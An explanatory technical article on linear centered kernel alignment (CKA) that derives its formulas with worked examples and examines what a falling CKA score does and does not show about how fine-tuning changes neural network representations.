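# Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure of change in neural network representations

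## Comparing a network with an earlier version of itself

Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of the same network, arrange the same set of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adopted it from earlier work on kernel methods to compare separately trained networks. Researchers now often use it instead to compare a model before and after further training. They compute the score at each layer and read a low value as evidence that the training has reorganised the model's internal representations. How far a low value supports that reading depends on how representations are defined and how the score is calculated from them.

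### From inputs to two matrices

A neural network processes an input in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the units that produce them are neurons. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers. Each layer outputs 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

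Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 restaurant reviews through GPT-2 Small and records the output of layer 8. A review has many tokens, so the researcher must reduce each review to one list of 768 numbers, for instance by averaging over its tokens. The result is a matrix with 1,000 rows, one per input, and 768 columns, one per feature. This matrix is the representation, meaning the activations of one layer on a fixed set of inputs. Different reviews would give a different matrix even if the network had not changed.

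The same 1,000 reviews then go through a second model, which yields a second matrix. Row 17 describes the same review in both matrices, and this pairing of rows is the only link between them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a linear CKA of 0.79 between two layers of one such model when the rows matched and 0.02 when they were shuffled.

The baseline is the model, checkpoint or layer that supplies the matrix for comparison. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The baseline is often the model before fine-tuning. Developers pretrain a model on a very large, general dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific one, such as reviews labelled positive or negative. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Methods that need fewer computing resources, such as LoRA, leave the original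 weights unchanged and train small additions to them.

*SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2026) reports that training slices as thin as a single row or column of a weight matrix, in several layers, often matches full fine-tuning. Its explanation is that pretrained features already concentrate most of the useful signal in a few directions. If that is right, a model can learn a new task while its internal representations change little. Test accuracy doesn't show whether this happened, because a model can score well whether it keeps its old way of encoding inputs or replaces it.

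### Why the columns do not line up

Comparing two matrices column by column fails for separately trained models, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. The next layer receives a weighted sum over all of them, which is the same in any order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows algebraically that reordering the neurons leaves the layer's function unchanged, provided each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Two networks can therefore behave identically even if every column of one is in a different position in the other.

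Order is not the only problem, because searches for matching columns have found no close counterpart for the great majority of neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared language models that differed only in the random seed used to start training. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in four others. They then measured how far each neuron's best correlation exceeded the one that a randomly rotated version of the layer would have given. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed their threshold, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search at three points in the training of GPT-2 Small and found that the share rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. These shares depend on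 the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is a matter of choice.

Part of the reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Two networks can hold the same information but mix it across their neurons in different proportions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes a strong version of this idea, based on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), in which models of the same design trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of activation space. Similarly, rotating a map by thirty degrees changes the towns' coordinates but not the distances between them.

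A fine-tuned model is an easier case because it starts with the baseline's neurons. Column 12 of the new matrix began as column 12 of the old one, so comparing them directly makes some sense. Several of the studies below do this with cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. But training doesn't necessarily keep the columns in place. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* extends its rotation account to checkpoints within a single training run. A direct comparison would register such a rotation as a large change even if the relations among the inputs had stayed the same, so researchers who care about those relations want a measure that ignores rotation.

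### One number per layer

A model with 40 layers and thousands of features per layer produces far more numbers than anyone can read. One way to summarize them is with principal components, which are directions in activation space ranked by how much of the variation across inputs lies along each. If the inputs are reviews that differ mostly in tone, the first component may run roughly from furious to delighted. Kornblith and colleagues plotted images from a standard test set along the first two components of a layer in two separately trained networks, and the two plots looked much alike. Two components may leave out most of the variation, though. In a language model that Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained for *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, the first two components of the final layer's feed-forward activations covered only 14.8% of the variation.

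Researchers can also study a representation with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation to test what can be read from it. Griffiths and Musolesi used probes to test whether pretrained models encoded who did what to whom in a sentence before any fine-tuning. They froze the body of each model, left the input embeddings trainable, and trained a linear layer on top to pick out the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" Across four model sizes, the frozen models scored between 36 and 45 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Models with random, untrained bodies scored about 25, and fully fine-tuned models scored 45 to 66. A probe of this kind tests for one property, which the researcher must choose in advance.

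Linear CKA measures the extent to which two models represent the same inputs as similar to each other. For a set of reviews, it calculates how similar the rows for each pair of reviews are in the first model, does the same for the second model, then compares the two sets of similarities. The score is higher if, for example, both models place two complaints about slow service close together and far from a review praising the dessert. The models' columns don't need to be matched, because each set of similarities comes from within one model. Rotating a representation, reordering its neurons or enlarging all of it by the same factor doesn't change the score.

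In an early test of linear CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different starting points and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most about 15% for any variant of canonical correlation analysis, until then a popular choice. The experiment tested whether these methods could recognise corresponding layers, but did not directly test how well they measure how much one model has changed.

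Computing one CKA score per layer gives a profile that fits on one plot. In a typical application, *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) compares a 40-layer vision-language model before and after it was fine-tuned to judge the depth of floodwater in photographs. The CKA between the two versions was 0.852 at layer 8. Scores were lowest in the middle of the network, falling to 0.395 at layer 17.

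CKA can also help forecast the outcome of fine-tuning. When developers fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images to text, it tends to lose some of its ability to classify images it was never fine-tuned on. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.959 between CKA after one pass through the training data and how much of that ability remained at the end. CKA at the end of training had almost the same correlation, 0.960, because the ranking of the runs hardly changed after the first pass. Such an early warning is useful even without a theory of what the score means, though the result may not carry over to other training schedules.

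### Reading a low score as reorganisation

Many papers go further and treat the score as a description of what happened inside the model. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), another robotics study, interprets lower values as a sign that "finetuning has reshaped the layer's representations". It also assumes that CKA on text tokens directly reflects how much language understanding the model has kept, which is a claim about ability. Griffiths and Musolesi found that, after full fine-tuning, CKA against the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable. They conclude that full fine-tuning "substantially reorganizes representations".

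*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) examines how bad training data affects a language model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical mistakes. The baseline was a model fine-tuned on clean data, so the CKA scores compare two fine-tuned models and don't measure how far either had moved from the pretrained model.

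Wrong labels did by far the most damage. Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94% to 58% when 40% of the labels were wrong, whereas typing errors and bad grammar barely affected it. Wrong labels also produced the lowest CKA, generally in the later layers. Ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the low scores, because clean models trained from different seeds scored at least 0.890 against each other, while the noise-trained models scored between 0.11 and 0.42. Many uses of CKA don't include this comparison between seeds.

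The researchers read the gap as structural change because, if noisy training had only rotated the representation, cosine similarity would have dropped while CKA stayed near 1. They therefore call a low CKA "definitive evidence that the inter-sample relational structure has been fundamentally altered". They also split the test reviews by whether the noisy labels had changed the model's prediction. In Qwen2's final layer, at the highest noise level, CKA was 0.260 for reviews with changed predictions and 0.612 for the rest. They took the 0.612 to mean that task performance understates how much the representation has changed.

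Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) rely on the same contrast in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They studied where fine-tuning on example instructions and answers affects a model, and used CKA to tell whether it "merely rotates the representation space" or restructures it. They interpret a value far below 1 as substantial restructuring. The study compared published base models with their fine-tuned versions, using Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2 from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and averaged over tokens to get one row per input.

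In the largest OLMo2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average position of the activations also moved sharply over the final five layers. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the weights changed most near the output. They concluded that new information overwrites old in the top layers, while the middle layers absorb it with little change. As a practical test, they applied LoRA only to one block of upper-middle layers in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 28% to 37.5%. This result supports their advice about which layers to train, but it bears less directly on whether a CKA of 0.94 amounts to restructuring. That is doubtful by their own criterion, which requires a value far below 1.

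Researchers have drawn much the same conclusion from a score of 0.94 and from scores below 0.2, using different kinds of baseline. A layer compared with itself on a fixed set of inputs scores exactly 1. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the layer scores 0.6 against its earlier version on the same inputs. What does that score show about how the layer has changed?

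## How linear CKA is computed and what a fall proves

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of numbers, one for each version of the layer. A score of 0.6 therefore proves that the tables differ by at least a certain amount. It does not identify the kind of change that produced the difference, and an example with four inputs shows why.

### From activations to a score

Suppose a researcher runs four restaurant reviews through a layer with two features, before and after fine-tuning. The first feature tracks whether a review is favourable, and the second tracks whether it concerns the food or the service. The feature values form matrix X before fine-tuning and matrix Y after it.

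| Review | Baseline (X) | After fine-tuning (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Praise for the service | 3, −1 | 1, −3 |
| Complaint about the food | −3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Complaint about the service | −3, −1 | −1, −3 |

Fine-tuning has shrunk the first feature to a third of its size and tripled the second. Nothing else has changed.

The calculation starts by centering each feature, which means subtracting its mean over the inputs. The columns above already average zero, but real activations rarely do. Without centering, adding 10 to the first feature for every review in both models raises the score from 0.22 to 0.96, because the shared offset outweighs everything else. With centering, the score stays at 0.22. The original kernel alignment score had no centering. Cortes and colleagues added it in 2012 because the older score reacted to shifts in the mean, according to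 *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025).

Centering also means that shifting every input's activations by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. In the largest OLMo2 model, for example, the average activation moved sharply over the final five layers, but that movement can't have contributed to the fall in CKA to 0.94 at the last layer.

The next step is to build a Gram matrix for each model, a table of the dot products for every pair of reviews. For the two favourable reviews in the baseline, the dot product is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. In list order, the dot products for the review praising the food are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in the baseline, and 10, −8, 8 and −10 after fine-tuning. Its nearest neighbour therefore changes from the other favourable review to the complaint about the food.

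A centered Gram matrix contains the same information as the distances between all pairs of inputs. If K is the baseline's matrix, the squared distance between inputs i and j is K(i, i) + K(j, j) − 2K(i, j). *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) gives the formula for converting distances back to dot products. So comparing K with L, the fine-tuned model's Gram matrix, means comparing the shapes of two clouds of points.

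To make the comparison, multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the results. Each row in the example contributes 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72, so the total is 288. This total, the inner product, grows with the overall size of the activations. The last step removes that effect by dividing by the norm of each table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both norms are √1,312 here, and 288 / 1,312 is 0.22. In symbols,

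CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where tr(KL), the trace of the product, is a compact way to write the inner product. If each table becomes a single list of 16 numbers, the formula is the ordinary cosine between the two lists, as *SOTAlign* (2026) shows in general. The score is high when pairs of inputs with a high dot product in one representation also have a high one in the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls this agreement in "global second-order geometry".

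### The same score from features

The second common formula never compares inputs with each other at all:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The matrix YᵀX has one entry for each pairing of a baseline feature with a new feature. The entry for baseline feature a and new feature b is the sum of X(i, a) Y(i, b) over all inputs i, which equals the covariance of the two features times a constant.

The two formulas agree because they add the same terms in a different order. The entry of K for inputs i and j is the sum of X(i, a) X(j, a) over the baseline features a, and the entry of L is the sum of Y(i, b) Y(j, b) over the new features b. Multiplying these entries and adding over all pairs of inputs gives a sum of terms X(i, a) X(j, a) Y(i, b) Y(j, b). For fixed a and b, the terms add up to the square of the sum of X(i, a) Y(i, b) over i, and adding these squares over all pairs of features gives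 ‖YᵀX‖². In matrix notation, tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖². The same argument with X in place of Y shows that ‖K‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, and likewise ‖L‖ = ‖YᵀY‖, so the denominators also agree.

In the example, YᵀX has 12 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the sum of its squared entries is 144 + 144, which is again 288. The choice between the formulas depends mostly on memory. Kornblith and colleagues compared representations of 75,804 tokens in one experiment. A Gram matrix for that many inputs has about 5.7 billion entries, while the size of YᵀX depends only on the widths of the two layers.

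Because the sum of squares in the feature version can't be negative, the cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if every feature of one representation is uncorrelated with every feature of the other. In practice, using few inputs raises the score even for unrelated representations. Josse and Holmes point out that when each representation has a single feature, the score is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two features. A CKA of 0.6 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, and a CKA of 0.25 to a correlation of 0.5, so CKA scores look low to anyone used to reading correlations.

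Statisticians used the same formula decades before machine learning researchers did. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, called it the RV coefficient and used it to measure the similarity between two configurations of the same n points. It became popular in ecology and in food science, where a researcher might have tasters' ratings and chemical measurements for the same wines. Kornblith and colleagues arrived at it through the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a test statistic from 2005 for whether two sets of variables are independent. Linear HSIC is ‖YᵀX‖² divided by (n − 1)², and normalising it gives linear CKA. Josse and Holmes remark that researchers working on kernel methods seemed to have overlooked the work on the RV coefficient, although the two fields share a lot. They also caution that a coefficient of zero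 shows the absence of a linear relationship, which in general is weaker than independence, and the same applies to linear CKA.

### Why the largest components dominate

A third way of writing the score, also from Kornblith and colleagues, shows which parts of a representation it depends on. Each principal component of the baseline assigns every input a position along it. Let uᵢ be the list of these positions for component i, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of the squared positions before scaling, which is proportional to the variance along that component. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the new representation. Then

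CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Each term takes one component from each representation, squares the correlation between their patterns over the inputs, and weights the result by the variance of both components. The features in the four-review example are uncorrelated, so they are the principal components. Their λ values are 36 and 4 in the baseline and 4 and 36 afterwards, so the numerator is again 36 × 4 + 4 × 36 = 288.

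Because the weights multiply, large components count for far more than their share of the variance. For example, a representation might have two components, one carrying 90% of the variance and the other 10%. If training keeps the large component and replaces the small one with a pattern unrelated to either, the CKA score is 81/82, or about 0.99. If training instead keeps the small component and replaces the large one, the score is 1/82, or about 0.01. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of methods, finds the linear combinations of features that correlate best. Its mean squared correlation is the same sum without the variance weights, so it is 0.5 in both cases, because the layer has kept one of its two patterns.

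Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They compared two image classifiers trained from different starting points and found that the Gram matrices matched in their large components, and that this shared part had far fewer dimensions than the activations. The networks, which sorted images into ten classes, shared about ten dimensions in the second-to-last layer, which has 64 units. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ along most of a layer's directions, as long as those directions carry little variance.

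Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, learned linear transformations that made an image model's similarities more like people's, using data in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. One transformation was trained only to match these choices, while another also had to preserve each image's close neighbours. They calculated CKA on all the components, then on the ten largest alone, then on the rest. On the ten largest, the second transformation's output resembled that of the first. On the rest, it matched the original model more closely. The second transformation also preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of images, compared with only 12.2% for the first. A low CKA between the original model and a transformed one could thus reflect a change in the broad layout of the inputs, even if most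 of them keep their closest neighbour.

The same weighting lets a few extreme inputs control the score if they account for most of the variance.

### Which changes leave the score alone

Rotating a representation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity. The Gram matrix of the rotated version is XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so the score can't change. The same holds for reflections and for reordering the neurons. Multiplying all the activations by a constant α multiplies the Gram matrix by α², which cancels when the score is normalised.

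*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) states that two centered matrices have a CKA of 1 if and only if one representation is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other, counting reflections as rotations. Because centering removes any uniform shift, a representation that has also shifted uniformly still scores 1 against its old self. A cosine of 1 means that the two Gram matrices are proportional, so all distances between inputs have changed by the same factor. After rescaling, the two clouds of points have the same distances and can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

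The fine-tuning studies that use CKA to tell rotation from other kinds of change are therefore right that any score below 1 rules out a pure rotation. But such a score doesn't show that the layer was restructured, because rescaling individual features also lowers it. In the four-review example, Y is X with one column divided by 3 and the other multiplied by 3. Both features survive, and the reverse operation recovers X exactly, yet the score is 0.22. A quarter turn would not recover X, even though it would swap the two axes and put the large spread back where it was, because each row of Y is paired with a row of X. A turn in one direction would put praise for the food where the complaint about the food used to be, and a turn in the other direction would put it where praise for the service used to be.

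If a representation has two uncorrelated features, one with M times the variance of the other, and training reverses that ratio, the linear CKA between the representations before and after training is 2M / (M² + 1). This approaches zero as M grows.

#### The case for ignoring rescaling

Some researchers want a measure that ignores such changes. The next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If training changes X to XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W to A⁻¹W, the product stays the same and nothing downstream is affected. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should therefore be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, as CCA is.

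The compensation can even be exact within a single neuron. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. Tripling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and dividing its outgoing weights by 3, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, treat this as an unavoidable symmetry. They distinguish "weak" alignment, where a linear map and a shift turn one representation into the other, from "strong" alignment, where individual neurons match. They prove that, for networks that solve a hard enough task with no more neurons than they need, weak alignment in adjacent layers implies strong alignment. But in ReLU networks, even strong alignment allows each neuron its own scale, so two strongly aligned networks could still have a low CKA.

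#### Why Kornblith and colleagues rejected it

Kornblith and colleagues object to measures that are invariant to every invertible linear transformation, partly because they proved that such measures can't tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs.

The proof is short. Let X and Y both have n rows and p columns, with p at least n, and suppose that no row of either matrix is a combination of the others. Add p − n further rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same with Y to make Y′. Now let A be X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and XA = Y. A measure that ignores invertible transformations must then score X and Y identically against any third representation, whatever X and Y contain. With GPT-2 Small's 768 features and 500 reviews, such a measure would generally give a trained layer and a table of random numbers the same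 score. (Centering removes one dimension, which shifts the threshold by one but doesn't rescue the measure.)

The theorem doesn't apply when inputs far outnumber features, which a researcher can often arrange, so Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction is meaningful. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, so during training a later layer will learn to use a large feature sooner than a small one. Networks trained from different starting points also tend to share their largest components, which suggests that the sizes aren't arbitrary. These are good reasons to care about scale when comparing separately trained networks, but they are weaker for a fine-tuned model whose later layers have already adjusted to the new scale.

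In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider a linear readout trained to recover a target from each representation, and measure how well the two readouts agree on average over random targets. If the training penalises large readout weights, the average agreement, once normalised, is linear CKA. If it penalises the readout's activity instead, the average agreement is the CCA score. The penalty on weights weakens the readout of small features, because reading them requires large weights. In the four-review example, the best readout of tone is nine times as strong as the best readout of topic before fine-tuning, and one ninth as strong afterwards. Without any penalty, both tone and topic could be read perfectly before and after fine-tuning.

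On this account, a fall in CKA concerns how easily a later layer can read information from the representation. The average is also over randomly drawn targets, most of which nobody would want to predict. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) accordingly uses linear CKA to describe global geometry and advises against treating it as a direct proxy for linear separability or task equivalence.

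### The evidence from matching layers

The main evidence for CKA was the layer-matching test, in which it succeeded 99.3% of the time. Kornblith and colleagues trained the ten convolutional image classifiers, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten, so the variants of CCA did little or no better than chance. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, succeeded only 22.2% of the time, so much of CKA's success on these networks depended on dividing out the overall scale.

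They also trained classifiers on each layer to check whether a high CKA score means that little has changed between layers. They made a network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but the deepest version reached only 91.3%. In that version, CKA scores showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The accuracy of the classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. These results support that reading of a high score, but they don't test what a low score means.

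CKA's advantage over CCA mostly disappeared when the layer-matching test was repeated on Transformers. The test used ten models trained to translate English into German, with activations recorded at four points within each of 12 sublayers.

| Where they recorded the activations | Linear CKA | CCA (mean squared correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| After layer normalisation | 78.6% | 87.8% |
| After the scaling step | 95.6% | 87.8% |
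| After attention or feed-forward | 86.0% | 95.3% |
| After the residual connection | 73.6% | 95.2% |

Researchers usually record a language model's layers after the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's result to its input. Linear CKA did worst there. All the methods did much better than chance in the test on Transformers, and Kornblith and colleagues note that CKA detected a consistent difference in scale between the two types of sublayer, which CCA can't detect. Still, the 99.3% figure comes from small image classifiers, so it lends less support to the studies of fine-tuned language models that now rely on CKA.

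### What a score of 0.6 proves

Because CKA is a cosine, a score sets an exact minimum on how much the Gram matrix has changed. Picture K and L as two arrows with an angle θ between them, where cos θ is the score c. Rescaling L slides its tip along a line. The closest that tip can come to the tip of K is the perpendicular distance from K to the line, which is sin θ times the length of K. So even after the most favourable rescaling, the mismatch between the two matrices is

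√(1 − c²)

as a fraction of the norm of the baseline's centered Gram matrix. For c = 0.6 this is 0.8.

This conclusion holds regardless of how training works or how the researcher chose the inputs. The relations between the representations of those inputs have changed by at least that amount, and no rotation, shift or uniform scaling explains the change. The formula gives some perhaps surprising results for scores from the studies in the previous section.

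| CKA | Smallest mismatch between Gram matrices | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | Largest OLMo2 model, up to layer 56 |
| 0.94 | 0.34 | The same model, last layer |
| 0.89 | 0.46 | Lowest score between clean models trained from different seeds |
| 0.852 | 0.52 | Flood-depth model, layer 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | The hypothetical layer |
| 0.395 | 0.92 | Flood-depth model, layer 17 |
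| 0.11 | 0.99 | Lowest score for a model trained on noisy data |

At a score of 0.94, the Gram matrices differ by at least 34%, even though the score is only 0.06 below 1. Between scores of 0.395 and 0.11, the mismatch barely changes. Two models that differ only in their random seed can be further apart than the OLMo2 model's last layer was from its baseline, though the models and tasks were not the same. The formula measures the size of a change but doesn't give a threshold above which the change is remarkable.

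Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of the same kind in *ATTNDIFF*, a paper on detecting whether one language model was secretly made from another. Their method changes a single word in each of 60 prompts, for example from "never" to "always", and records how this shifts the model's attention between earlier words. It then compares two models' shifts using linear CKA. To explain why fine-tuned copies score close to 1, they prove that if the centered Gram matrix changes by at most a fraction ε of its norm, with ε below 1, the score falls by at most 2ε².

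The published result can be rearranged to show that a score of c requires a change of at least √((1 − c)/2). For a score of 0.6, this minimum is 0.45, compared with 0.8 from the cosine argument. Both bounds are correct, but the published one is looser because its proof adds up worst cases, while the cosine argument uses a right-angled triangle to get the exact minimum. In the same paper's measurements, Llemma, a mathematical model made by further training a relative of Llama-2-7B, scored 0.9856 against Llama-2-7B, and its Gram matrix had changed by 0.177. For that score, the cosine argument gives a minimum change of 0.169 and the published bound gives 0.085.

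Although a low CKA score implies a large change in the Gram matrix, the converse is false. Doubling every entry of the matrix gives ε = 1 and a CKA of exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues also report that unrelated models have values of ε close to 1, and they present this as the reason for those models' low scores. But their bound rules out no score once ε passes about 0.71.

A fall in CKA also proves that the activations have moved, but the minimum movement it guarantees can be small. Zhang and colleagues show that the change in the Gram matrix is at most the change in the activations multiplied by the sum of the two representations' norms. The guaranteed minimum depends on the participation ratio, an estimate of how many principal components carry most of the variance. If the two versions have the same total variance, the activations must differ, even after the best rotation, by at least √(1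 − c²) / (2√R) of the baseline's norm, where c is the CKA score and R is the baseline's participation ratio. For a score of 0.6, this minimum is 40% when one component carries all the variance and 8% when R is 25. A modest movement could therefore be enough to cause a large fall in a layer whose variance is spread across many components.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance left between two representations after the best rotation. In the four-review example it is 89% of the baseline's norm, so the movement is large on either measure. Harvey and colleagues work out how far this distance and the distance between Gram matrices can diverge. A small Procrustes distance always means that the Gram matrices are close. The reverse holds only if the difference between the Gram matrices is confined to a few dimensions. When it is spread over many, two representations can have similar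 Gram matrices and still be far apart after the best rotation.

A fall in CKA does not identify the kind of change. Suppose two layers both score 0.6 against their baselines, so that in each case the Gram matrices differ by 80%. The first layer has two uncorrelated features, one with three times the variance of the other, and fine-tuning reverses the ratio. This only requires multiplying one feature by 1.73 and dividing the other by the same number, which the next layer can undo by adjusting its weights. The second layer has five components of equal variance, and fine-tuning keeps three and replaces the other two with patterns unrelated to anything in the baseline. A linear probe could still recover everything from the first layer, but it could recover nothing of the two lost patterns from the second.

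## What "reorganisation" can mean

Researchers who report that fine-tuning has reorganised a layer may mean any of five changes. Training may have rotated the layer's axes, made existing features stronger or weaker, added new features beside the old, changed which inputs lie nearest to which, or changed either the information in the layer or what the network computes from it. Several of these changes usually happen at once in a real model, but small constructed cases can separate them, and linear CKA treats each one differently.

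### Rotated axes

Before fine-tuning, the representation of the four restaurant reviews places praise for the food at (3, 1) and the complaint about the service at (−3, −1). An output layer that calls a review favourable when its first number is positive would get all four right. Rotating the representation by a half turn changes the sign of every number. The distances between reviews stay the same and CKA is exactly 1, but the same output layer would get all four wrong. After a quarter turn it would get two right, no better than guessing.

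The half turn destroys no information, because a retrained output layer could use the new numbers as easily as the old one used the originals. How much damage it does depends on whether the later layers adjust. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in sequence with its output layer frozen, so that layer could not adjust, and compared LoRA with updates to a separate memory table. Wu reports CKA only as an auxiliary statistic because it is unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling, which do change the input to a frozen output layer.

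That study mainly measures how far the activations moved, as a share of their original size. On general mathematics inputs, they moved by 97% with a single LoRA adapter trained on all the tasks and by 26% with the memory table. Wu also derives the exact effect of a movement on the output. When a model chooses between two tokens, its margin in favour of one changes by the dot product of the movement with the difference between the two tokens' output weights. In the half-turn example, the representation of praise for the food moves by (−6, −2). The output layer uses only the first number, so the margin goes from 3 to −3. A movement of any size at right angles to the difference in weights would leave the margin unchanged.

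Something close to this first kind of change occurs in trained networks. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image classifier on one task after another while replaying stored examples from earlier tasks. The network kept its accuracy on the first task, but its activations for a fixed set of first-task images drifted further with each new task. The relations among those images, as measured by CKA, were much more stable than the individual activation vectors. A rotation or a uniform shift would produce this pattern. A researcher who looked only at CKA would underestimate how far the activations had moved.

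### Stronger and weaker features

Rescaling the two features of the four reviews lowered CKA to 0.22 without any loss of information. A network can produce the same effect without rescaling any neuron, by having more copies of one feature than of another.

Yamins and Nayebi use this in a proof. Two versions of a network rely on the same two uncorrelated features of equal strength. In one version, M neurons carry the first feature and one neuron carries the second. In the other, these numbers are swapped. If the copies of a feature share its outgoing weight equally, both versions compute the same function, and an invertible linear map turns either representation into the other. But each copy adds to the Gram matrix, so the features are weighted M to 1 in one version and 1 to M in the other. CKA between the versions is then 2M / (M² + 1), the same formula as for a reversed ratio of variances.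 With ten copies it is 0.20, and it approaches zero as M grows.

So two representations can match perfectly under a linear map and still have an arbitrarily low CKA score. But Yamins and Nayebi show that if CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation and a uniform rescaling bring the two representations close together, so each input's position in one predicts its position in the other. To fix the problem with low scores, they suggest keeping a single copy of each feature and giving all the features the same length before calculating CKA. That requires knowing what the features are, which researchers rarely do for a large model. The proof shows that duplicating features can drive the score to zero, but not how often fine-tuning does anything similar.

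### New features beside the old

Suppose the baseline layer encodes only the tone of a review. Fine-tuning leaves that feature exactly as it was and adds a second one, uncorrelated with tone, in a direction the layer wasn't using. If the new feature has m times the variance of the old one, the formula from principal components gives the score directly. The baseline has one component, with variance 1, and the new representation has two, with variances 1 and m. Only the old component matches anything, so the numerator is 1 × 1, while the two norms are 1 and √(1 + m²). Therefore

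CKA = 1 / √(1 + m²)

This is 0.71 for m = 1, about 0.32 for m = 3 and 0.10 for m = 10. Nothing has been lost in any of these cases. An output layer that classified tone before fine-tuning still works without adjustment, since it gives the new direction no weight. The half turn gave a perfect CKA score, but the output layer failed on every review.

CKA falls less if the baseline already spreads its variance over many features. The ratio m is then the new feature's variance divided by the square root of the sum of the squared old variances. Adding a feature of variance 3 to a layer with 25 uncorrelated features of variance 1 gives a CKA of 0.86.

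CKA is also symmetric, so the score is the same whichever representation comes first. If the baseline had contained both features and fine-tuning had erased the larger one, CKA would again be 0.32 for m = 3. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a layer has gained a feature or lost three quarters of its variance.

The added material doesn't have to be useful. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similarity to it. They rejected CKA as the penalty because a network could lower it by keeping the reference solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

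Suppose two representations share an identical signal with k dimensions, and the second also contains random noise in many other dimensions. With P inputs, CKA falls to at most about √(k / P) as the noise grows. For a signal with 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

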